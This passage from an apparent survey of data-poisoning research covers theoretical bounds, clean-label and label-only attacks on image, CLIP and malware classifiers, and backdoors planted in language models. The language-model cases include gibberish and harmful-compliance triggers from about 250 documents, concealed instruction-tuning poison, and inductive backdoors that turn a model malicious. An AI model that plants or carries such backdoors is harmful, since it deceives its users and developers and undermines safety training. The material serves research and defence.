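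However, each rule learns from only a small part of the data. As t grows, the blocks must stay large enough to train an accurate rule, so the total number of examples needed grows a little faster than dt/ε. Blum and colleagues also construct classes for which any learner needs a number of examples proportional to dt/ε, so voting is close to the best possible method for those classes.

The voting argument does not depend on the poison having true labels, so it works equally well against false ones. Blum and colleagues conclude that when t is limited, clean labels do not make the problem fundamentally easier in the worst case, although they may help for particular classes or algorithms. Control of the labels matters much more when the amount of poison is unlimited, because enough false labels can outvote any clean dataset. It is not known whether an attacker with unlimited correct examples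 can do more than one who adds only m. None of the paper's impossibility proofs requires more than m.

### Replacing clean examples

Other theorists studied attackers who can replace examples as well as add them. In a p-tampering attack, the attacker controls each training example with probability p and can swap it for another correctly labelled one. Goldblum and colleagues describe this as the clean-label version of the noise studied by Valiant and by Kearns and Li. In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017), the replacements are always inputs that the true distribution can produce, so the poison can consist entirely of ordinary examples. These attacks raise the error on a chosen input only by an amount proportional to p, so the attacker must control a large share of the data to raise it by a large amount.

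An attacker who chooses which examples to replace needs far fewer. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, start from the probability q that the learner misclassifies the target after training on a random clean dataset. They prove that an attacker can raise this probability to at least 1 − γ, where γ now stands for the remaining chance of failure, by replacing at most

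$$\sqrt{m\,\ln\frac{1}{q\gamma}}$$

examples with other correctly labelled ones. With 50,000 training examples and a 1% chance of failure, the attacker needs at most 679 replacements if q is 1%, and 831 if q is 0.01%. A target that the learner rarely gets wrong is therefore hardly safer than one it gets wrong more often. But if no clean dataset would make the learner fail, q is zero and the theorem gives the attacker nothing.

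Tosses of a fair coin show why the number grows with √m. In 10,000 tosses, more than 5,116 heads come up only about 1% of the time, but changing 117 tails to heads is enough to push a typical sequence past that count. Mahloujifar and colleagues apply a general version of this fact to training sets. If a random clean dataset has even a small chance of making the learner fail on the target, then almost every other dataset can be turned into one that does by replacing at most roughly √m examples.

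Their proof shows that such a dataset exists, but finding it could take an unrealistic amount of computing, and the attacker has to see the whole training set first. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, removed both obstacles. Their attack runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and it chooses each replacement using only the examples seen so far. But the attack requires q to stay above some fixed level as m grows. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends polynomial-time attacks on learners to any starting probability that is not negligible.

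*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) points out that these theorems do not show how many test inputs are vulnerable. For a well-designed learner, the number can be very small. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) lets the attacker replace b of the m examples with anything, including examples with false labels. If b/m approaches zero as the dataset grows, any class that is learnable without an attacker is still learnable with one.

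One of Gao and colleagues' learners trains on a random sample of √(m/b) examples, where m is the number of training examples and b is the number the attacker can replace. With a million examples and 100 replacements, it uses 100 examples, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 1%. This method discards nearly all the data and works only if the attacker does not know which examples the learner will draw. They also give a voting method that does not need this secrecy.

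If the attacker can replace a fixed share η of the data, more data no longer removes the risk. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best possible error in the realizable case is proportional to dη. For example, suppose the rules can label d different inputs in any combination, and each input makes up slightly less than η of the data. An attacker who knows the target can replace every training example of it, so the learner has to guess its label. Any of the d inputs can be attacked this way, and together they make up about dη of all test inputs, whereas an attacker who does not know the target can erase only one of them. The replacements can be correctly labelled copies of other examples, so requiring correct labels does not prevent this attack.

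### When no rule fits perfectly

Blum and colleagues study only the realizable case because it is unclear how to define a clean label otherwise. Outside that case, correctly labelled poison can even ruin overall accuracy. Suppose a learner chooses a dividing point and assigns label A to everything on its left and label B to everything on its right. The clean data have 10 examples at position 1 that are truly B, 90 at position 2 that are truly A, and 100 at position 3 that are truly B. No dividing point fits them all. The best one, between positions 2 and 3, misclassifies 10 examples, or 5%.

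The attacker now adds 81 examples at position 1, all with their true label B. The learner switches to labelling everything B, because that gives 90 errors and the old dividing point would give 91. Its error on the original data rises to 45%, and it misclassifies every input at position 2. The bound e/p does not protect against this, because the attack has raised e.

Labels can also vary at random, as when annotators disagree about a blurred photograph. Theorists call learning without a perfect rule the agnostic case. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues explain this case with a coin in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025). The learner sees a record of earlier tosses and has to guess the result of a new one. The attacker knows that result and can alter a share η of the record.

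Suppose the record has 504 heads in 1,000 tosses, the attacker can change up to ten of them, and the learner guesses whichever side is more common. If the new toss is heads, the attacker changes five heads to tails and the learner guesses tails. If it is tails, the attacker does nothing and the learner guesses heads. The learner is wrong either way, although always guessing heads would be wrong only about half the time. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that, for some very simple class of rules, an attacker can force any learner that makes no random choices to err at least twice as often as the best rule in the class.

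A learner can reduce the damage by randomizing its guesses. Suppose the probability that it guesses heads rises steadily from 0, when 40% of the recorded tosses are heads, to 1, when 60% are. Altering 1% of the record then changes this probability by only five percentage points. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best possible excess error, meaning the error above that of the best rule in the class, is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1 and η = 1%, this is on the order of 10%, compared with about 1% in the realizable case. Their guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices in advance.

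The attacker in these results may use false labels. But when honest annotators disagree about an image, either label could be genuine. An attacker who can see or predict the labels could therefore bias the training data without using any false labels, by submitting many ambiguous images and keeping only those that receive the useful label.

### What does not carry over to neural networks

The guarantee on overall error is of little use for a network flexible enough to fit almost any labels. In the dog and fish attack of Shafahi and colleagues, the last layer had more weights than there were training examples. The VC dimension of linear rules is at least the number of weights, so it also exceeded the number of examples, which makes the bound useless. The attack still hardly reduced accuracy on other photographs, which the theory does not explain.

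Feature collision also undermines the assumption that the class contains a true rule with a reasonable margin. A linear rule can label both the poison and the target correctly only if its boundary passes through the tiny gap between them in feature space. If the victim trains every layer, a theorem about linear rules on fixed features does not apply.

The impossibility results do not apply directly to natural images either, because they concern the worst true rule and the worst distribution. Natural images may be easier to protect than points on two touching circles. Gao and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on real data. They found that models with higher ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, possibly because they memorise more of their training data. Two common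 methods for reducing memorisation, dropout and a penalty on large values, did not help.

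## 2021 onward: labels assigned by models, web pages and scanners

The theorems on correctly labelled poison apply only if somebody labels the attacker's examples correctly. Checking every example is too expensive for the largest datasets, so developers take labels from cheaper sources, such as half-trained models, picture captions on web pages, paid annotators or virus scanners. Each source gives an attacker a different kind of influence over the label.

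### A model that labels its own training data

In semi-supervised learning, most of the training examples have no label. The leading methods use the current model to guess a label for each unlabelled input, then train on the input and the guess as if a person had supplied the label. Carlini (2021) attacked this step in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*. The attacker can add unlabelled images and wants the model to assign a target image to a class the attacker chooses.

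Adding the target image alone is not enough, because the model will probably guess its true class from similar labelled images. The attacker therefore adds a whole series of images. The series starts at x′, a labelled training image that truly belongs to the attacker's class, and ends at the target t:

$$x_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,x'+\alpha\,t,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

Each image is a blend of the two, so at α = 0.1 it is nine parts x′ and one part target.

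Early in training, the model learns the label of x′. It gives the same label to the next image in the series, since a small change in the input rarely changes the output. Once the model is confident enough (above 95% in one method), the training program treats the guess as a real label. This makes the model more confident about the following image, and the process repeats along the series. In one run Carlini recorded, the model learned the labelled end of the series after about ten passes through the data, and the wrong label reached the target at around the eightieth pass.

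The attack's success depends on how the images are spaced. Carlini tried eleven patterns, and the best one put three times as many images near x′ as near the target. Poisoning 0.1% of CIFAR-10 takes about 50 images. With the best spacing, about three of them fall in the last tenth of the series, and the attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts. With a density proportional to (1 − α)², almost none fall there except the target itself. The label then stopped spreading at about α = 0.9, and all eight attempts failed.

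Across three image datasets and the three leading training methods, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% poison and 91% with 0.5%. Each combination had only eight attempts. A larger experiment trained 1,600 models with half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the training time, and the attack succeeded 51% of the time. Success varied by target class, with 85% for birds and cats and 25% for horses.

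More accurate training methods were more vulnerable. The attack succeeded over 80% of the time against the three newest methods but rarely against four older ones, which got only about 60% of test images right. Better methods make more use of the unlabelled data, including the poison. However, Carlini acknowledges that he may have tuned the attack to the newer methods. Extra hand-labelled images helped in some cases. With 4,000 labels instead of 40, the attack's success rate against MixMatch fell from five in eight to one in eight, but against FixMatch it stayed at seven in eight.

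The attacker in these tests knows at least one labelled training image. In a version without this knowledge, the attacker starts from any image of the desired class and links it to several others as well as to the target. With 1% poison in this version, the model misclassified the target every time but assigned it to the attacker's class only about half the time.

A person glancing through the data might throw out the blended images, which look like double exposures. Carlini therefore also made the series with an image generator, so that one object gradually turns into another, and succeeded in nine of ten attempts with 1% of the data poisoned. Both versions work only because nobody labels these images, since an honest labeller would switch to the target's true class somewhere along the series.

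### Captions written by strangers

The attacker regains control of the label when a model learns from captions. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. One network f turns a picture a into a list of numbers, and another network g does the same for a caption b. Training raises the inner product f(a)·g(b) for matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. To classify a new picture, developers compare it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and choose the description with the highest inner product.

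Whoever publishes a web page supplies both the picture and its caption, and nobody reviews the pair before training. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked a single input by pairing the target picture with several captions about the desired class, such as basketball. They found these captions by searching the training data for the class name.

The attacker needs training to move the picture towards the false caption, but training can also reduce the loss by moving the caption towards the picture. Ordinary false labels do not have this problem. Using many different captions solves it, because moving the one picture is simpler than moving all of them.

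Three poisoned picture-caption pairs among 3 million made 40% of the trained models put the target picture in the attacker's class, out of 1,000 possible classes. In a collection of 15 million pictures, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. For a trigger attack, Carlini and Terzis pasted a small patch onto many different pictures and gave them captions about the target class. With 300 such pairs among 3 million, or 0.01%, the trigger worked on 50% of test pictures. Neither attack measurably reduced overall accuracy.

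Carlini and Terzis contrast these amounts with the roughly 1% that earlier attacks with true labels had needed. Much of the difference comes from the false captions, since five falsely labelled photographs were enough in the face-recognition attack of 2017. Later researchers kept using false captions. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a study of defences, gives false captions to 1,500 pictures containing triggers in all but one of its attacks.

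### Buying a share of a web-scale dataset

Someone who posts poisoned pairs online still has to wait for a crawler to find them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes a more reliable route. Publishers of the largest image datasets distribute lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. If a website's domain registration expires after the publisher makes the list, whoever buys the domain controls what later users download from it.

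| Dataset | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% (about 200,000) |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% (about 750,000) |

COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released on 30 August 2022, because its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some domains had expired by then. Both shares are well above the 0.01% that Carlini and Terzis needed for their trigger. Han and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset. However, the work measured how much of the data an attacker could control, and nobody trained a poisoned model on either dataset to obtain these figures.

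The lists also contain the captions, so an attacker who buys a domain can change the picture but not the text. They can still create a false pair if the caption already names the class they want. This reverses the attacker's usual position in a clean-label attack, because the label is fixed and the attacker replaces the whole picture.

Publishers can prevent such substitutions by listing a digital fingerprint of each picture, which lets users reject any file that has changed. The measurements date from when the datasets were new, so they do not show how many publishers and users now do this, and some datasets may still be vulnerable. Fingerprints also cannot detect pictures that were already poisoned when the publisher made the list.

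### Triggers without any labels

Some networks learn from pictures without labels. MoCo v2, a common method of this kind, makes two randomly cropped and altered versions of each picture and trains the network to give both versions similar features that differ from those of other pictures. Developers then train a simple classifier on these features with a small labelled set.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, who helped design the hidden-trigger attack, and other researchers planted a trigger during the first stage of training, which uses no labels. The attacker pastes the same patch onto unlabelled pictures of one category, such as a breed of dog. The network learns to use the patch to match two versions of a picture, and since the patch appears only with this breed, it places the patch and the dogs close together in feature space. The classifier later learns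 from correctly labelled pictures that this region means the breed, so it can also assign the breed to a picture of something else that has the patch on it.

There is no label to predict, so the patch does not have to compete with a label that is easy to predict, as the sticker on the speed-limit sign did. The attacker therefore needs no false labels.

The researchers poisoned about 650 pictures in ImageNet-100, a set of 100 categories from ImageNet. These made up 0.5% of the dataset and half of the target category. They trained the final classifier on a clean, labelled 1% of the data. Over ten experiments with MoCo v2, the classifier wrongly assigned an average of 461 of the 4,950 patched test pictures from other categories (about 9%) to the target category, compared with 23 for a clean model. The rate varied from about 2% to 30% between experiments, and accuracy on clean pictures did not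 fall.

The attack's effect also depended on the training method. In one experiment, a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, put only 26 pictures with the patch in the target category. A network that learned by reassembling shuffled pieces of pictures also showed no effect. These results fit the explanation that the patch gains its influence when training compares two versions of a picture.

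### Changing what a word means to an image generator

Image generators also learn from captioned pictures, but an attacker can poison them while keeping the captions accurate. *Nightshade* (2023) targets one concept in users' prompts, such as "dog". The attacker takes accurately captioned pictures of dogs and changes their pixels slightly, so that the generator's feature extractor represents them as cats. This extends feature collision from a single target image to a whole concept. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures learns to draw something like a cat when a user asks for a dog.

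Such an attack is feasible because a generator may learn from billions of pictures but from far fewer for any one concept. Nightshade's designers suggested that such tools might push developers to negotiate licences for training data.

The protection works only if the pixel changes survive until training. In 2025, other researchers published LightShed, a tool that learns to recognise changes such as Nightshade's and removes them from the pictures. A developer who cleans the data this way trains on ordinary pictures of dogs with accurate captions. Artists cannot easily respond, since pictures already online keep the old changes.

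### Attackers who change only the labels

An annotator controls the labels but not the pictures. False labels alone can easily make a model fail on one input, but planting a trigger is harder because no training picture contains it.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-image Backdoor*, avoided this problem with a naturally occurring trigger. They attacked models that list every object in a picture, and their trigger was a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The annotator finds the training pictures that contain all three and falsifies one entry, for instance by leaving out the traffic light or adding a truck. The model then makes the same mistake whenever it sees the combination. In their tests, the attack succeeded on up to 98.2% of pictures with the trigger, and shorter combinations worked better than longer ones.

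This is close to a subpopulation attack, because the model misclassifies ordinary pictures with the combination even when no attacker is involved. Rong and colleagues point out in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) that the attacker cannot add such a trigger to a picture at will, and that the method does not suit models that give each picture a single label.

In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) found a way to plant a trigger of the attacker's choice in a single-label model. In their method, FLIP, the attacker first trains a separate model, called the expert, on pictures with the trigger and false labels, as in the attacks of 2017. The attacker keeps the expert private and uses it only to choose labels for the victim's clean pictures.

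At each recorded stage of the expert's training, with parameters $\theta_k$, FLIP compares two training steps. One uses the poisoned pictures and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same pictures without the trigger, but with adjustable labels, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. FLIP changes the labels to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}.$$

Both steps start from the same parameters, so if $g_p$ is the gradient on the poisoned pictures and $g_u$ the gradient on the clean ones with adjusted labels, this is the same as

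$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\|g_p-g_u\|^2}{\|g_p\|^2}.$$

Geiping and colleagues had altered the pixels of correctly labeled images to imitate the gradient of a false label. FLIP instead changes only the labels of images, to imitate the gradient of images with a trigger.

Each adjusted label gives a score for every class, but an annotator has to choose one class. FLIP therefore ranks the pictures by how far the highest score for a wrong class exceeds the score for the true class. If a picture of a truck scores 2.0 for "truck" and 3.5 for "deer", the difference is 1.5. The attacker relabels only the pictures with the largest differences.

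Jha and colleagues mostly tried to make models classify trucks with a trigger as deer. The table shows the attack success rate by the number of changed labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 1,000 changes are 2% of the labels.

| Dataset, network and trigger | 150 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, faint stripes | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, patches in four corners | 28.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
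| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, three pixels | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19, faint stripes | 2.3% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32, faint stripes | 8.2% | 24.7% | 45.4% | 82.2% | 95.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, faint stripes | 10.6% | 31.6% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 57.0% |

Changing 1,000 labels for the striped trigger lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 92.4% to 90.7%. Relabelling random trucks, or the pictures whose pixels best matched the stripes, took about ten times as many changes. The choice of pictures therefore matters a great deal, and pixel similarity to the trigger is a poor way to choose them.

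FLIP works best when the attacker knows the victim's network and data. With 1,500 labels changed, an attack designed for a ResNet-32 still succeeded 98% of the time on a ResNet-18, but the success rate was only 40% when the victim retrained the last layer of a large pretrained model. Knowing the training images mattered more than knowing the network.

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the main attack with 1,500 changes and got 99.7% success. Of these changes, 1,297 were to pictures of trucks and 1,209 assigned the label "deer", so nearly a fifth of the pictures labelled "deer" showed something else, which is easy to see. When Dey and Islam removed pictures whose labels did not match features from a network trained without labels, success fell to 0.2% for trucks and deer, but it was still about 24% for three pairs of more similar classes.

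In knowledge distillation, a teacher model takes the annotator's place. Developers label pictures with the teacher's outputs and train a smaller student model on them. The student does not learn an ordinary trigger, because the teacher labels clean pictures correctly. Jha and colleagues trained a teacher whose trigger worked 99.9% of the time, but in the student it worked on only 0.2% of pictures. When they used FLIP to design the teacher's outputs, the student did learn the trigger. These outputs give a probability for every class, so the attacker can make finer changes than an annotator who must name one class.

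In 2026, Xu, Yang and colleagues returned to natural triggers in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. They train an image generator to find a feature, such as a background colour, that some pictures already have and that is unrelated to their class. The attacker relabels the pictures that show it most strongly and later uses the generator to add it to any picture. Across six datasets, changing 0.5% of the labels gave an average attack success rate of 92.1% and reduced accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

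In the same study, Xu and colleagues found that FLIP did poorly outside simple datasets and often lowered accuracy by more than eight points to reach 50% success. This contradicts Jha and colleagues' results less than it seems to, because Xu and colleagues wanted the trigger to work on every class, whereas Jha and colleagues' best results are for trucks alone. Some of the comparisons also assumed that the attacker did not know the victim's network.

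### Labels from virus scanners

Companies that train malware detectors often take their labels from antivirus programs, because experts cannot examine hundreds of thousands of files. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who wants these programs to mislabel files, unlike attackers who plant triggers in harmless files.

The attack exploits the fact that antivirus scanners rely heavily on short, specific patterns in a file, while machine-learning detectors classify the file as a whole. A small change can therefore reverse a scanner's verdict but barely move the file in a detector's feature space. The attacker makes copies of a target file with such changes and submits them for scanning. If a developer collects the copies and their verdicts as training data, the detector learns the wrong label for that region of feature space and misclassifies the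 unaltered original. The attack can make the detector accept malware or block harmless software.

Yang and colleagues tested it on 60 target files, half of them malicious, using 13 antivirus engines and eight detectors that represent files in different ways. The combined labeller marked a file as benign only if all 13 engines did. With about 100 poisoned copies per target, or 0.06% of the training set, the detectors misclassified 92.08% of the targets on average (96.66% of the malicious files and 87.50% of the benign ones). Because the researchers attacked all 60 targets at once, the poison made up 3.7% of the training set. With about five copies per target, the average fell to 56.25%. The detectors' performance on other files hardly changed.

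The attacker never writes a label and does not need to know anything about the detector. The attack seems to meet NIST's definition of a clean-label attack, even though the labels are false and an expert who examined the files would correct them. The attacker influences the labeller without having access to the label, and NIST does not list this as a separate capability.

A test on VirusTotal, which runs each file through about 70 antivirus engines, suggested that the attack could get harmless files labeled malicious but not malware labeled harmless. Altered harmless files went from no detections to an average of 26, well above the ten or so at which dataset builders commonly call a file malicious. Altered malware went from 52 detections to 29, so it would still get the correct label. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues also assumed that developers would collect the attacker's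 files, and they did not test whether the attack survives routine steps such as removing near-duplicates or rescanning files later.

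## 2021 onward: language models, where the label is text

A virus scanner assigns one of two labels, but in a language model's training data the label is text, and the attacker often writes it.

### What counts as the label

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and the label takes a different form in each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. For a document with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the loss is

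$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

which is the cross-entropy loss with the next token as the label. A document of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 labels, and its author wrote all of them.

In instruction tuning, the next stage, each example is a request with a response, and the response is the label. The loss has the same form as before, but developers often compute it only on the response's tokens. The examples may come from paid contractors, public datasets or the users of an earlier model.

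In preference training, an example is a request x with two responses, and the label says which one is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the preferred response, $y^{-}$ the rejected one, $p_0$ the model before this stage, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. An annotator who swaps the two responses reverses the push. This is a label-only attack if other people wrote the request and both responses.

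### About 250 documents at every model size

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption the attacker needs more poison for them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They trained each combination from three random starts, for a total of 72 models.

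Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 documents made up a tiny share of the training text.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
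|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured its success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. A rise of 50 after the trigger means noticeably degraded text, and in these models the rise exceeded 200. The larger models learned the trigger at about the same stage of training as the smaller ones, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

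One likely reason is that no clean document contains the trigger, so adding clean text does not counteract the poison. In the subpopulation attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, every clean member of the group did support the right answer, so the attacker had to add poison in proportion to the number of clean members. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution.

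They found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

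The behaviours were narrow, however. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not test whether such a trigger survives the instruction tuning and safety training used on commercial models. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. More complex behaviours may also need more poisoned data.

Planting 250 documents seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. The attacker in their study writes the whole document, so the experiment doesn't test attacks in which someone else supplies the labels.

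### Phrases that other people write

Research on false labels in language data began with much smaller models. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues used ordinary phrases as triggers in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020). If a poisoned model rates any text containing "James Bond" as positive, the attacker does not have to insert the phrase at test time, because film reviewers will write it anyway. The attack targets natural inputs, as a subpopulation attack does, but selects them by a fixed phrase.

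A developer who notices the fault could search the training data for "James Bond", so Wallace and colleagues looked for poison that does not contain the phrase. They started with negative sentences about the film, labeled "positive", and replaced one token at a time until none of the phrase's tokens remained.

To choose replacements, they simulated one step of the victim's training and measured how the attacker's loss depended on each token. A pixel can change slightly, but a token cannot, so they compared whole replacements. If e is the list of numbers that represents the current token and e′ the list for a candidate, the attacker's loss changes by about

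$$(e'-e)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e}\,\ell_{\text{adv}} .$$

They tried the 50 candidates with the lowest values and kept the best. They averaged over several surrogates to avoid relying on one set of parameters.

They poisoned a classifier whose training data contained 67,439 examples. Fifty poisoned sentences that named the film made the classifier mislabel every negative test sentence about it, while 50 that did not name the film made it mislabel 49% of them. Accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. Omitting the film's name hides the attacker's target, but the poisoned sentences still carry false labels. For example, one that contains the words "a big fat waste of time" is labeled "positive".

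Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, with no separate labels, and tried to make it write negative comments about the Apple iPhone. With 150 poisoned comments that never named the phone, nearly 20% of the model's texts about the iPhone were negative. The poisoned comments included complaints about other products, some of them invented. A labeller would find no false answer to correct in those comments, since people do complain about phones.

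### Correct answers in instruction data

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, compared false and true labels directly. They again wanted a phrase to make a model answer "positive", but on tasks that did not appear in training. They poisoned five of ten datasets, each with about 500 examples of judging sentiment or detecting toxic comments, trained the model on all ten, and tested it on 13 other tasks of these kinds.

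They chose the poison using a simple model that adds up a weight for each word. If the phrase occurs c times in a text with the label "positive", and the model gives that label a probability p, one training example pushes the phrase's weight up by an amount proportional to

$$c\,(1-p).$$

This rule multiplies the push from the sticker example by the number of times the trigger appears. One review in the paper mentions James Bond three times, and a language model gives it only a 22% chance of being positive, so the push is 3 × 0.78 = 2.34. Another mentions him once and gets a 92% chance, so its push is only 0.08. The attacker prefers the first review, although both are labeled "positive".

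With 100 poisoned examples, the model misclassified 55.6% of negative texts containing the phrase when the examples had true labels, and 92.8% when they had false labels. With true labels, the rate rose to 71.6% for 200 examples and 77.6% for 400, still below the rate for 100 falsely labelled examples. The smallest model, with 770 million parameters, was harder to poison with true labels, misclassifying 24.8% of these texts.

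Many of the examples that looked most useful had wrong labels in the original datasets, and Wan and colleagues removed these by hand. The rest were often only slightly positive, so an honest labeller might choose the other answer, as in Kirci and Gursoy's attack on text classifiers.

Wan and colleagues also used false answers to make a phrase disrupt almost any task, from translation to summarising. The attacker put the phrase into requests from many tasks and gave the phrase itself as the answer. The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of examples. With 756 poisoned examples from two tasks, the average score fell by 10.6 points when the phrase was present, compared with 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. With examples from 36 tasks, the score fell by more than 40 points.

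### An annotation that is always right

The correctly labelled reviews work because they are hard to classify. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, found a stronger effect with clear answers. They fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which each correct option had a small annotation beside it, such as "Reward: 5", and the wrong options had "Reward: 0". The training label was always the letter of the correct option.

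When a wrong option carried the high annotation at test time, the models chose it on 97–100% of questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Models trained on the same questions without annotations chose it 12–16% of the time. On questions without annotations, the models trained with annotations still averaged 72–78% accuracy, so an ordinary test would not reveal how strongly they depended on them. The result held for three families of models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Replacing the word "Reward" with "Temperature" or the invented word "Florp" worked equally well.

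This differs from the sticker on a correctly labelled speed-limit sign. The sticker tells the network nothing that the sign does not, but a multiple-choice question can be difficult, and the annotation always gives the answer. Its value as evidence grows quickly with its reliability. Suppose there are five options and the annotation marks the right one with probability r, and otherwise a random wrong one. For a reader with no other evidence, the marked option is

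$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/4}$$

times as likely to be correct as any particular unmarked option. The ratio is 4 when r is 50%, 76 when r is 95%, and infinite when r is 100%. At that point, following the annotation fits the training data perfectly, even when the question itself points to another answer.

Jia and Wu saw a similar rise when they varied the reliability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, a model followed a misleading annotation 5.3% of the time after training at 50% reliability and 94.6% of the time after training at 100%. Its accuracy without annotations fell only from 91% to 86%. On mathematics problems, accuracy without annotations fell from 81–87% to 32–41%, so ordinary testing would have revealed a problem. Jia and Wu cannot tell whether the difference comes from the type of question or from other changes in the training.

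In a test with one instruction to ignore the annotation, two models still followed the annotation on 97% and 100% of questions. A model trained on "Reward" annotations also followed star ratings on 91% of questions and quality labels on 80%, though it had seen neither in training.

Preference training had a weaker effect. Jia and Wu trained one model with DPO, using the correct letter as the preferred response and a wrong letter as the rejected one. When the annotation marked a wrong option, that option received the highest score on 81% of questions at β = 0.05 and on 62% at β = 0.1, compared with 99% after ordinary fine-tuning. They measured only the model's immediate scores for the option letters, not its completed answers.

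The study has no attacker, and Jia and Wu describe what it found as an accidental counterpart to a clean-label trigger. An attacker could produce the same effect by contributing annotated questions with correct answers, but would later need to place the annotation in the model's input. Most of the experiments annotated every training question, but in mixtures with only 1–10% annotated questions, accuracy under a misleading annotation still fell as the share rose. Some models follow annotations even without such training. One trained only on general instructions chose the marked wrong option 59.7% of the time.

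### Harmless examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning on correct or harmless answers can also change a model's behaviour outside the task in the training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved in unrelated conversations as if it were in the 19th century, for instance by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on individually harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, and it took on his persona.

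Betley and colleagues also describe an "inductive backdoor", in which neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data. In one example, they trained a model to play the Terminator only as the hero he is in the sequels. The model turns malicious when a prompt says the year is 1984, the setting of the first film, in which the Terminator is a villain. It can infer the villain's role from the films' plots, which it had already learned. They did not test realistic attack settings or whether a developer could detect the data.

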